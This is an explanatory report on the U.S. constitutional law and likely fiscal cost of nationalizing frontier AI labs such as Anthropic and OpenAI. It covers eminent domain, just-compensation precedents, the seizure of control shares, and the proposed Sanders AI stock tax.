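# Takings compensation and the fiscal cost of nationalizing frontier AI labs

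## Ways the government could acquire an AI company

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company, or of control over it, to the government. In the United States, the companies at issue are the frontier labs, the handful of firms and corporate divisions that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Constitution allows the federal government to take such a company but requires it to pay the owners. The compensation could be very large. According to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026), Anthropic was aiming at a value of $1.4 trillion as it prepared to list its shares in November 2026. The cost would depend heavily on how the government acquired the company. Some methods would require it to pay for the whole company, while others would leave most shares with their current owners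 and cost far less, or in theory nothing.

### The power to take property

The Fifth Amendment provides that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation." Courts have explained that this is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear burdens that belong to the public as a whole (Justia's *Just Compensation* collects the leading statements). Just compensation normally means fair market value on the date of the taking, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

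The text of the Takings Clause only sets a condition on taking property. In *Kohl v. United States* (1875), however, the Supreme Court held that every national government needs the power to acquire property, and added that a rule about paying for what the government takes implies that the government may take it. Lawyers call this power eminent domain and using it condemnation. Most of the case law concerns land, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes the power as covering personal property too, and Porcaro includes patents, copyrights and corporate stock among the things the government can seize.

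Officials generally need a statute to condemn property. A president who seized a lab without one would face the objection that forced President Truman to return the steel mills in 1952. With a statute, the government can go to court to take the property and concede that it owes compensation, which is called direct condemnation. It can also act first and leave the owners to sue, which is called inverse condemnation. Those suits mostly go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order officials to stop. An AI company's shareholders could thus contest whether Congress had authorized the seizure, but if they lost, they would mainly be left to dispute the price.

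The "public use" condition would give a lab's owners little help. Courts long ago stopped requiring that the public literally use the property. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court let a Connecticut city condemn homes for a redevelopment plan involving private developers, because economic development is a public purpose and courts defer to legislatures on what the public needs. National defense or the control of a dangerous technology looks easier to justify than economic development. Under *Kelo*, the government still may not take property from one private party for the sole purpose of giving it to another, even at full price. That limit might block a plan to condemn a lab and hand it to a favored competitor, but it almost certainly would not block a plan to run the lab as a public body.

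### Owning a company and controlling it

A share of stock usually carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who runs it. Porcaro imagines a simple company with 100 million identical shares at $2 each. Buying the whole company costs $200 million. Buying 51% costs $102 million, about half as much, and gives the government the same power to hire and fire directors, while the remaining shareholders keep 49% of the profits. Those shareholders might sue, arguing that the government had effectively taken their shares too. Porcaro thinks their case would be much stronger if the government shut the business down than if it kept it running more or less as before.

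Many technology companies separate voting control from economic ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock and controls 61% of its votes. Alphabet, Google's parent, has three classes of shares with equal economic rights but ten, one and zero votes per share. The non-voting shares trade at only a slight discount to the one-vote shares, but this is poor evidence of what control would cost, because an outside investor's vote decides little when the founders and other leaders hold the ten-vote shares. At OpenAI, a nonprofit owns 26% of the stock and appoints the entire board.

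Anthropic has gone furthest in separating control from economic ownership. Under its listing documents, a single Class T share lets a trust appoint a majority of the directors, and a single Class F share gives an entity called the Founder LLC 50.1% of the votes. Whoever held both shares would control Anthropic, though neither carries any claim on the company's economic value.

The government could also gain control of an AI company without acquiring its shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a range of measures that starts with mandatory reporting and model testing, moves to a government say over which models a company may release, then to classified development and priority access to chips and power, and ends with outright seizure. If the government stopped short of seizure, it might pay the owners nothing, since regulation requires compensation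 only when it goes so far that a court treats it as a taking.

### Five routes

The simplest way to nationalize a lab is to acquire all its shares, either through an offer that shareholders accept or by condemnation. The government would get the whole company, including its debts and contracts, and would pay the full market value of the stock. Shareholders would probably ask for a premium as well. The total payment is the gross cost. The net cost subtracts the value of the business the government would then own, so it better reflects what the public gives up.

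A cheaper option is to condemn only the control shares, which at Anthropic would mean the Class T and Class F shares. Porcaro doubts that a court would price them at zero, since control of such a company is worth something, but thinks the price might be well below the value of the whole company. Judges might be suspicious of the approach because it is new. Porcaro also expects the other shareholders to sue and warns that engineers could leave, which would leave the government in control of much less than it intended.

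Congress could instead impose a stock tax, which a company pays by handing over its own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a tax in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026. Under the bill, a company with N shares outstanding would issue another N to the Treasury, which would then own 50% of the company. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. To give the Treasury a fraction f, the company must issue fN/(1 − f) new shares, so a 20% stake would take one new share for every four existing ones. The Treasury would pay nothing if the courts accepted the levy as a tax. If they ruled it a taking, the government would owe the owners compensation for what they had lost.

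The government may also obtain a minority equity stake by agreement. It already owns shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms, often in return for federal money that was originally offered without that condition, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described a possible similar deal for a frontier lab. An owner who freely consents has no takings claim. Consent given under regulatory pressure is more doubtful. The law professor Ilya Somin sees legal objections to that as well, but weaker ones than to outright confiscation (*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A small stake brings a share of the profits but usually very little control. The exception is a golden share, which typically carries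 a veto over certain decisions.

Finally, the government could leave the companies in private hands and acquire computing capacity. Developing and running frontier models takes very large data centers, and the government could lease space in them like any other customer or commandeer it for a time. If it commandeered the space, it would owe the owner compensation, usually the rental value. In 2021 the Supreme Court found a taking even in a state law that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Leasing or commandeering space would give the government machines but no researchers, and it would still need a model to run on them.

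### The companies

Anthropic and OpenAI are the simplest targets because each company is itself the lab. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta's AI lab is part of a social media business, and xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX. To acquire DeepMind, the government would have to buy all of Alphabet or make it split the lab off. Investors cannot buy shares in DeepMind alone, so a lab split off this way would have no market price to go by. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would require such a split for large companies that have both AI and other businesses, as his office explained in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and its tax would fall on the AI part.

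Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own very large data centers and rent out computing to customers that include the labs. A government that bought only a stand-alone lab would still depend on another company's buildings and chips, and that company might have influence over government decisions. The Cairo Review recounts an episode in 2026 in which Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and the government temporarily restricted access to the model. The number of companies to acquire depends on the purpose. A government worried about one dangerous model may need only its developer. The Senate bill targets AI wealth in general, so it covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, the computing hardware for them, or advanced robotics, which includes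 hyperscalers and chipmakers as well as the labs.

### How the question became practical

Nationalizing an AI company was mostly a hypothetical subject until February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance within the United States and final targeting decisions without human intervention, according to the German broadcaster DW. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to agree (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). He threatened otherwise to declare it a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over domestic industry. Invoking the Act meant using the software whether or not Anthropic agreed, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted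 Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September over one dissent (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026), but Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The dispute was over who decides what a model may do, which the government could also settle by acquiring the company.

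Sanders announced his bill on June 2, and three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before then. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea as a step toward fusing corporations with the state. Writers on the left then called for complete nationalization, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, proposed waiting until investors had lost faith, which is also when the two companies would be cheapest. An analysis in The Cairo Review considered a formal takeover still unlikely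 and listed compensation among the questions that would be hard to resolve quickly.

The United States has never condemned a company worth a trillion dollars, so any cost estimate has to combine several kinds of evidence. Court decisions establish what owners can demand and how far the government could push the price down. Share prices and private funding rounds show what investors have lately paid for the labs, which may differ from what a judge would award. Estimates for the leasing route depend on the costs of building and renting data centers. Past federal takeovers show what owners actually received, often after years of litigation, and the recent equity deals show what companies will agree to give up. Budget rules determine how a purchase would appear in the federal accounts. Bills and opinion polls provide evidence of whether Congress would approve the money.

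## What courts require the government to pay

The Constitution requires "just compensation" but gives no method for calculating it. The Supreme Court has developed one over more than a century, in disputes over a river lock, a triangle of land in Boston, a tugboat, a laundry and summer camps. No court has priced a taking on the scale of a frontier lab, but the justices stated most of their rules in general terms, so it is possible to predict roughly where a judge would start with an AI company and what the two sides would dispute.

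### Market value on the date of the taking

In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court started from the principle of indemnity, which holds that the owner should be in as good a financial position as if the government had not taken the property. The justices accepted that this could be measured in several ways, but kept to market value, in cash, on the date of the taking, as a practical standard. They acknowledged that this standard was imprecise, and that market value was at best "a guess by informed persons" where neither the property nor anything near it had sold recently or in significant amounts.

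Shares in a large listed company are easier to value than land, because identical shares trade all day at a public price. In a footnote to *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the market-value standard is most accurate for readily salable articles such as merchandise, which are ordinarily worth what they sell for. Listed stock fits that description better than almost anything else the government could take. The compensation still depends heavily on which day's price is used. If a company's shares are worth $1 trillion in total, a 10% move in the price changes the compensation by $100 billion.

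In 1979 the Supreme Court limited compensation to market value even though that left the owner unable to continue operating as before. A Lutheran synod ran three nonprofit summer camps along the Delaware River, and the government wanted the land for a recreation project. The government offered $485,400. The synod asked for about $5.8 million, the cost of building equivalent camps elsewhere, because new camps would have to meet regulations from which the old ones were exempt. A jury put the market value at $740,000, and the Court held that the synod could claim only market value. The government's expert had found eleven recent sales of comparable camps nearby, which were enough to establish a market. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (1984) describes the same result for a public landfill, although the local government that owned it had a duty to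 replace it.

If the government took an AI lab, the government rather than the owner would probably ask for replacement cost, because buying similar chips and buildings and training another model could cost far less than the shares are worth. The synod's defeat counts against that request. The Court held that market value is the normal measure whenever it can be found, and that reasoning applies equally when replacement cost is below market value.

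Judges may depart from market value when it is too difficult to determine, or when paying it would cause "manifest injustice to owner or public." Because the exception covers injustice to the public, the government's lawyers could argue that taxpayers should not have to buy out shareholders at the top of a boom. The court acknowledged in its 1979 opinion that the government had used the exception in earlier cases to dispute market prices it considered too high. A large bill alone would probably not count as injustice to the public, because the public would receive property worth that amount.

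A law review note, *United States v. Fuller*, lists moving costs, legal fees, lost profits and lost goodwill among the losses that market value does not normally cover. The government also does not pay for an owner's special attachment to the property, so a founder who would not sell at any price would receive as much per share as an index fund holding the same stock. The synod also argued that its camps had benefited the community, and the Court replied that a private owner cannot collect compensation for the public's loss. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may put a stated public purpose ahead of profit, but its shareholders could not collect compensation for the good it does for other people.

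The government can take property before a court sets the final price. Under a 1931 statute that the Court interpreted in *Miller*, officials could deposit their own estimate of the price with the court, take title at once and settle the difference later. Three landowners in that case each collected $850 from the deposit and had to return part of it when the jury awarded less. The government owes no interest on the money it deposits. If a nationalization law copied this procedure and the government deposited $700 billion for a company that a court later valued at $1 trillion, it would owe interest only on the remaining $300 billion. At 6% simple interest, three years of litigation would add $54 billion.

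### The owner's loss and the taker's gain

The best-known statement of what compensation measures comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion in *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910). The city had laid out a public street across 2,955 square feet of land owned by the Chamber of Commerce. A neighboring wharf company held an easement, which gave it a permanent right to cross the land and to have light and air over it, and a savings bank held a mortgage. The three together claimed $60,000, the value the land would have had with a single owner and no restrictions. The city argued that the court had to value each interest as it stood, which came to $5,000, because the wharf company lost nothing when the land became a street.

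Holmes agreed with the city. He wrote that the question was "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained," and that the Constitution did not require valuing the land as an unrestricted whole when nobody had held it that way.

The government would owe an AI company's shareholders nothing extra for the technology's strategic value, such as a lasting military advantage for the United States, because that advantage was never theirs to use. They could still claim compensation for the profits a private owner would expect from selling software to the military, since an ordinary buyer of the company would pay for those.

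The Boston decision also bears on companies with several classes of stock. An outside shareholder in a founder-controlled company owns a claim on the profits and has very little say in how the business runs. A court following Holmes would value that claim and ignore any extra amount one buyer might pay for all the classes together, unless a private buyer could realistically have acquired them all.

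### Price changes that the government causes

A government usually gives warning before it takes property, and the warning can change the price. The landowners in *Miller* held brushland near the site of the Shasta dam in California. The reservoir would flood a railroad, and one probable route for the new track crossed their land. Buyers arrived, developers laid out lots, and a settlement known as Boomtown grew up. The government had committed itself to the project in August 1937 but did not take the land until December 1938. The Court held that the owners could not collect any increase after August 1937 that came from the likelihood of the taking, because anyone who bid up the price was speculating on what the government would be compelled to pay.

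The rule does not cover parcels outside the original project. If the government later expands the project to take one, it must pay the full price, including any value the land gained from being next to the project.

Six years later the justices applied the same reasoning to a wartime shortage in *United States v. Cors* (1949). The owner bought a worn-out Coast Guard tug for $2,875 in March 1942, spent about $5,700 on repairs, and did some of the work himself. That October the War Shipping Administration requisitioned the tug and offered him $9,000. He asked for $20,000. The Court of Claims found that the tug's market value was $15,500 and attributed $5,000 of that to increased wartime harbor traffic and the government's own need for vessels.

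Five justices held that the government did not have to pay for the part of the price that its urgent demand had created, which they called "hold-up value." They reversed the award because the lower court had not separated that part from the effect of busier harbors. Four justices dissented, three of them in an opinion by Felix Frankfurter, according to Muir's law review note on the case.

The exclusion is narrow. The majority explained that the government's need for cargo ships might raise the price of rowboats, but if it took a rowboat, the exclusion would cover only the increase caused by its demand for rowboats. A board of judges advising the wartime shipping agency had also concluded that a general rise in prices or earnings should not reduce an award. The tug's owner was still entitled to any value his repairs had added.

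The deduction for government demand would probably be small for the labs. Federal orders for AI services raise a lab's earnings, but they are not demand for the lab itself. A general boom in AI shares driven by private investors seems closer to ordinary market demand than to demand created by government requisitioning. The government's argument would be stronger if the Treasury had already pushed up the prices of AI companies by buying large stakes in them, since the next company it took would then be in much the same position as the requisitioned tug.

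A threat of nationalization could also push down a lab's price. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that courts must ignore any fall in value due to the prospective taking once the government "was committed" to the project, because the government must not profit from a fall that its own plans have caused. The case concerned a power company's permanent right to flood 1,540 acres near the Roanoke River, land the government later needed to flood for its own dam. The right was valuable only to the extent that someone might use it, and the government's decision to build the dam had ended any chance that the company would. Three dissenting justices thought the right was therefore worthless.

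Suppose a company's shares are worth $1 trillion on the day before Congress passes a law to take it over. Because investors expect a low payment, the shares fall to $700 billion by the date of the taking. Over the same weeks, similar companies that nobody plans to nationalize fall by 10%. The court should exclude the fall that the law caused but count the 10% decline, which gives a value of about $900 billion. If speculators had instead bid the shares up to $1.2 trillion in the hope of a generous settlement, the value would still be about $900 billion. Finding similar companies would be hard, because a law that nationalized one frontier lab would frighten investors in all the others.

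The two sides would also argue about when the government became committed to the taking. In *Miller*, the President had approved the project in December 1935, surveyors had marked out alternative routes by March 1936, and Congress had appropriated money twice before authorizing the project in August 1937. The Court still accepted August 1937, the date the government had proposed. On that approach, an unpassed bill or a remark by the president would probably not count as commitment, and price changes before the commitment would stay in the valuation whichever side they helped. The rule in *Virginia Electric* also covers only falls in value caused by the prospective taking. If a lab had lost value because the Pentagon blacklisted it or regulators restricted its models, its owners would have to show that the action was a step toward the taking, or bring a separate claim.

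### Taking a building and taking a business

Investors in an AI lab pay mostly for intangible value. Going-concern value is what an operating business is worth beyond the separate value of its assets. The Court has allowed compensation for it in some takings and refused it in others.

The main authority on the owner's side is *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893). A private company had built seven locks and dams on the Monongahela River in Pennsylvania and charged boats to pass through them. It had built the last one, lock number seven, partly because the federal government urged it to. In 1888 Congress told the Secretary of War to buy that lock for no more than $161,733.13 or, if the company refused, to have it condemned. The statute excluded the company's franchise, its legal right to collect tolls, from the price. The trial court followed this instruction and awarded $209,000.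 The company had offered evidence that the lock was worth at least $450,000 with its tolls.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award. It reasoned that the value of property depends mainly on what it earns for its owner, and much less on what it cost to build. It also noted that the government, once it had the lock, could charge the same tolls itself. As for the statute, the Court said that Congress may decide what property the public needs, but judges decide the amount of compensation. A law that nationalized an AI lab and told the courts to count only its buildings and chips would very probably fail for the same reason. Congress can write a valuation rule only if it matches what the Constitution already requires, as the ban on wartime enhancement did in *Cors*.

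The company asked for $450,000, about 160 times the lock's annual revenue of just over $2,800. It justified this by predicting that new coal mines nearby would soon bring far more traffic, much as AI companies' prospectuses rely on forecasts of growth. The Court ruled that judges must take the tolls into account, but it did not say whether $450,000 was a fair figure.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court explained when the government must pay for a business as well as its property. The Army took over a family laundry's plant in Omaha in November 1942 and used it until March 1946 to wash for its own personnel. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the brothers who ran the company stayed on as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the machinery.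 The trial judge had told the jury to ignore the company's "trade routes," meaning its customer lists and its customers' loyalty. Five justices held that the company could also claim for the temporary loss of these trade routes.

Frankfurter wrote for the majority that when the government takes only a building, the owner can move the business elsewhere and keep its customers. Some customers may leave, but the government has not taken the business and owes nothing for it. When a city takes over a water company to run it, the old owner cannot profitably build a second set of pipes. He loses the whole business, so the city must pay for its going-concern value. The laundry's situation was closer to the water company's, because it could not sensibly buy a second plant while it waited for the Army to leave.

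The Army had no use for the laundry's civilian customers in Omaha. The majority thought this irrelevant because compensation depends on the owner's loss. The four dissenters objected that taxpayers were paying for something the Army had never used. The doctrine was less settled than later citations might suggest, since the tug and laundry cases were both decided by five votes to four, two weeks apart. William O. Douglas wrote for the majority in the tug case and for the dissenters in the laundry case, while Frankfurter did the reverse.

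If the government took one data center and left the lab free to rent another, it would normally owe compensation for the data center but not for the lab's lost business. If it took all the shares, it would acquire the whole enterprise, including customers, contracts and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The law protects model weights mainly as trade secrets, according to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026). Closing the lab after taking it would not reduce the compensation, because the owners would have lost the same business either way.

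The government would have a better argument about staff. The *Kimball* majority limited compensation to value that can pass from one owner to another. It wrote that good management gives a business some momentum under a new owner, but that the momentum fades unless the new managers put in effort of their own. A lab's researchers can resign, so a private buyer would pay less to allow for that risk, and the government's experts could reasonably make the same deduction. They should not be able to deduct for resignations that happen only because the buyer is the government, since the prospective taking causes that loss.

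Many labs also depend on data centers that belong to other companies, under contracts that will expire. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973), in which a grain company had built on land it leased from a railroad. The lease had seven and a half years left when the government condemned the company's interest. The Court sided with the company, because a private buyer would have paid for the likelihood that the railroad would renew the lease. The parties had agreed that the award would be $274,625 on the company's theory and $130,000 on the government's, as the U.S. Court of Appeals recorded in *United States v. Acres of Land More or Less in Whitman County*. A lab's owners could make the same argument about their computing contracts, at least where the supplier had good reason to renew.

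### One company priced three ways

Suppose a listed company has no debt and one billion shares trading at $1,000 each, for a total market value of $1 trillion. It owns $50 billion of data centers, chips and cash, and it expects a profit of $20 billion next year, all of it available to shareholders.

The simplest method adds up the assets and gives $50 billion, or 5% of the share value. This would be a reasonable price for the equipment if the owners kept the business.

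The second method values the profits the company will earn. A dollar received in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so an appraiser divides the profit of each future year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual return that investors demand for the risk, and adds up the results. The calculations below assume that profits grow at a steady rate for ten years and at 3% a year after that. If P is the profit in year eleven, all the profits from that year onward are worth P/(r − 0.03) at the end of year ten, and the appraiser divides that sum by (1 + r)^10 to get its present value.

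The *Kimball* opinion describes an older and more cautious version, which adds the value of the company's assets to the value of its earnings above a normal return on them, for as long as that excess is likely to last. A normal return of 10% on $50 billion in assets is $5 billion, which leaves this company with excess profits of $15 billion a year. Ten years of those profits, discounted at 12%, are worth about $85 billion, which brings the total to about $135 billion.

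| Method | Assumptions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Data centers, chips and cash | $50 billion |
| Assets plus excess profits | $15 billion a year for ten years, discounted at 12% | $135 billion |
| Discounted profits | 20% growth, 15% discount rate | $430 billion |
| Discounted profits | 20% growth, 12% discount rate | $630 billion |
| Discounted profits | 30% growth, 15% discount rate | $770 billion |
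| Discounted profits | 30% growth, 12% discount rate | $1.16 trillion |
| Market price | One billion shares at $1,000 | $1 trillion |

A court would probably start from the market price of $1 trillion. The asset figure leaves out what the company earns, which is the mistake the trial court made in *Monongahela*. The forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions: cutting the growth rate from 30% to 20% lowers the valuation by more than $500 billion at the lower discount rate. In *564.54 Acres* the Court accepted that appraisers can often value commercial property by its earnings, but when shares trade actively, a judge has little reason to prefer an expert's forecast to the price investors paid. The forecasts would be more useful as a check on that price, or as the main evidence for a lab whose shares do not trade.

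### What the experts would dispute

The shareholders would probably begin by asking for a control premium, the extra amount per share that a buyer usually pays to acquire a whole company, and Porcaro expects them to make this argument. A 20% premium in the example would add $200 billion. Their best point is that stock prices come from trades in small lots, and a buyer who wants every share normally has to offer more. The *Monongahela* record contains a similar gap between the value of the shares and the company's own valuation of its property. The company's 32,639 shares were worth about $100 each, or roughly $3.3 million in all, but it valued its works and franchise at no less than $4 million. Debt might explain the difference, and the Court did not say which figure was right.

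The government would respond by citing *Boston Chamber of Commerce*, which bases compensation on the owner's loss rather than the taker's gain. It would argue that each shareholder lost only a small stake without control. Private acquirers often pay a premium because of their plans for the company, and the government would say the value of those plans is the taker's gain. The owners could reply that in *Virginia Electric* the Court approved appraising the taken property as a whole and then dividing the value among those with an interest in it.

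Even then, someone would have to decide who deserved the premium. In a company like Anthropic, special shares carry the control, so most shareholders would have none to sell. The flooding right in the 1961 case is a possible analogy, because it also gave its holder power over someone else's property. The Court valued that right by how much damage it could do and how likely its owner was to use it. Porcaro points out that Anthropic warns investors its trust may act against their economic interests, so an expert could try to estimate how likely that was and how much it would cost them. No precedent shows how to do this for shares. A claim for a premium seems more likely to succeed if private bidders had recently made serious offers for the whole company.

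The government's experts would attack the market price. A newly listed company may have sold only a small part of its stock to the public. If 5% of the shares in the example traded freely, trading in $50 billion of stock would set the price of the other $950 billion. The government could argue that a sale of the whole company would exhaust the demand, and that probably no private buyer could pay $1 trillion in cash. This argument is weak for most shareholders, for the same reason that their claim to a premium is. An investor with a thousand shares could have sold them at the market price without moving it, so that price is what the investor lost. A founder or corporate backer with a tenth of the company could not have done so, and might have to accept a discount. Thin trading alone does not rule out the use of market value, since the eleven sales of summer camps satisfied the Court in *564.54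 Acres*.

The argument over future profits could involve the largest sums. In the most optimistic forecast in the table, about two-thirds of the value comes from profits more than ten years away. In his *Kimball* opinion, Frankfurter warned that past earnings may not continue and that business conditions are hard to foresee. He also required owners to prove the value of intangible property with "solid evidence," and to prove that it has any value at all, which courts assume for land and buildings. But a company that makes no profit can still have going-concern value, and gross income is one way to measure it. That helps labs with large revenues and larger expenses.

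A stock market listing would make this burden much lighter. Frankfurter described market value as "a summary expression of forecasts" about what people will want in the future. A listed lab's share price already reflects investors' expectations of distant profits, so a court can award that price without deciding whether the expectations are sensible. It should exclude only speculation about what the government will pay. An unlisted lab with the same prospects would have to persuade a judge that the profits were likely, and the government's experts could argue for the lower rows of the table.

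## Legal arguments for paying less than full price

Under the ordinary rules, the owners of a listed lab could expect roughly its market value. Several writers have proposed ways for the government to pay less. Because compensation is based on what the owners lose, these proposals have to leave them with something valuable or give the government a legal reason not to pay.

### Seizing only the control shares

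Porcaro argued in November 2026 that the government could take control of Anthropic without buying its profits, by condemning only the Class T and Class F shares. The company's listing documents create five classes of common stock and offer only one to the public (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The government would probably need both Class T and Class F. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support, so taking only the trust's share might not secure control. Taking only the founders' share might not either, because employees might not support a government that had just seized it.

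Porcaro thinks the ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim to compensation, because they knowingly bought into a public benefit corporation whose trust may act against their interests. The shareholders can reasonably reply that they accepted the risk that a particular trust and particular founders would give up some profit for the company's stated mission, but did not agree to let a government department decide which customers the company may serve. Porcaro himself suggests that Anthropic's long list of risks may omit a government seizure.

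His simpler example, the company with 100 million shares at $2 each, shows how the saving could disappear. Suppose the government pays $102 million for 51% of every investor's holding, and the remaining shares then fall to $1.50 because buyers distrust the new management. When the government takes part of someone's land, the owner can normally also claim for damage to the rest, a rule the Supreme Court mentioned in *Miller*. If judges applied that rule to shares, the government would owe another $24.5 million. If the remaining shares became worthless, it would owe $98 million on top of the original $102 million, for a total of $200 million, the price of the whole company.

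This rule helps only an owner who held both the part taken and the part left behind. Outside investors in Anthropic never owned any of the Class F share, so they could not easily use it. At OpenAI, the nonprofit parent appoints the board and owns 26% of the stock. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, the government condemns the power to appoint directors, and the stock falls by 20%. The nonprofit could claim the $52 billion loss on its own stake. The investors who own the other 74% would lose $148 billion and, like Anthropic's outside investors, could not easily use the rule.

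Those investors would have to argue that the government had taken their stock even though they still held it. A court would probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). As Musser explains, judges ask how far the government's action reduced the property's value, whether it upset reasonable investment-backed expectations, and whether it resembled a classic seizure. If officials ran the company for profit, the shares might barely fall and the claim would probably fail. If they stopped civilian sales and used all its computing for defense, the shareholders could lose most of their investment and would have a much better case. The discount is therefore most secure when the government makes little use of its control.

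The control shares would be difficult to price, since an appraiser might find no sale of anything similar. One possible benchmark is the control premium in private acquisitions. A 20% premium on the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking would put the value of control at $280 billion. The government would argue for a much lower figure, because acquirers pay most of that premium to ordinary shareholders.

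Even $280 billion is only a fifth of the company's value, but almost all of it would be a net cost because the government would receive no profits in return. Buying the whole company at the same premium would cost $1.68 trillion and bring in a business worth $1.4 trillion, for the same net cost of $280 billion. Seizing control alone would greatly reduce government borrowing and leave private investors with the risk that the business fails, but it would not lower the net cost of control.

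Congress would also have to consider the terms attached to the shares. At many technology companies, founders' high-vote shares convert to ordinary shares when someone else acquires them. If Anthropic's Class F share has a similar term, the government could pay for control and receive a share that no longer carries it, unless the statute overrode the company's charter.

### How the Sanders stock tax would work

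Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the government half of each company's profits and half of its votes without compensation. The bill's $200 million threshold counts only the development, distribution or sale of AI models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a figure the Treasury would adjust each year. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them. After that, the AI company could not own or lend to a business outside AI, or share a director with one.

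The company would have to issue the new shares regardless of what its charter says about shareholder approval. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that the tax would also apply to later share issues, which would keep the government's stake from falling below half. A lab that pays researchers in stock would have to create two shares for each one it gave an employee. If a company underpaid, the government would calculate the penalty using a 60% stake instead of 50%.

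The Treasury would receive every class of stock in proportion. In a company with one class, it would hold exactly half the votes, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one alone. At Anthropic, a literal reading of the bill would require a second Class T share and a second Class F share. The bill does not specify how two holders would divide the powers designed for a single holder.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in June 2026 that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the covered businesses were worth about $14 trillion. A hostile opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, put half of the equity in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, before any listing by OpenAI or Anthropic. The lower figure covers only those seven companies, while the bill also covers chipmakers and data center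 owners. Any estimate also depends on a guess about how much of a company like Alphabet would end up in its AI business after the separation.

The fund would aim to distribute 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, just over $1,000 for each American. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, objects that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. The government might have to sell shares to raise the cash, which would shrink its stake. Under the bill, however, no distribution can require a sale, so the fund would depend on dividends that its representatives would have to persuade company boards to pay.

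### Whether it is a tax or a taking

Before the bill's text appeared, Somin argued at The Volokh Conspiracy that it would be a taking. Stock is private property, he argues, and seizing half of it is as much a taking as seizing half of a house. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking because New York had made a landlord accept a cable box on a small part of her roof. He argues that calling the seizure a "tax" makes no difference, because otherwise the government could acquire anyone's house by demanding a one-time tax payable in land-use rights.

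The bill adapts a proposal by two other law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They start from the fact that the government can claim private property through taxation without paying its market value, so long as the proceeds serve the general welfare. A law review article, *Per Se Non-Takings*, likewise says that courts simply consider the Takings Clause inapplicable to taxes. A tax also doesn't have to be paid in money. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 decision in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the Court considered "ordinary articles of commerce." They think corporate stock fits that description.

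They also argue that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them. Dilution and confiscation are nearly the same to an investor. Someone with 1% of a $1 trillion company owns stock worth $10 billion, and would be left with $5 billion whether the government took half the shares or the company issued it an equal number of new ones. But the legal form may help the government. The company would owe the tax, as it owes corporate income tax, and shareholders do not ordinarily have a takings claim when a corporate tax lowers the value of their stock.

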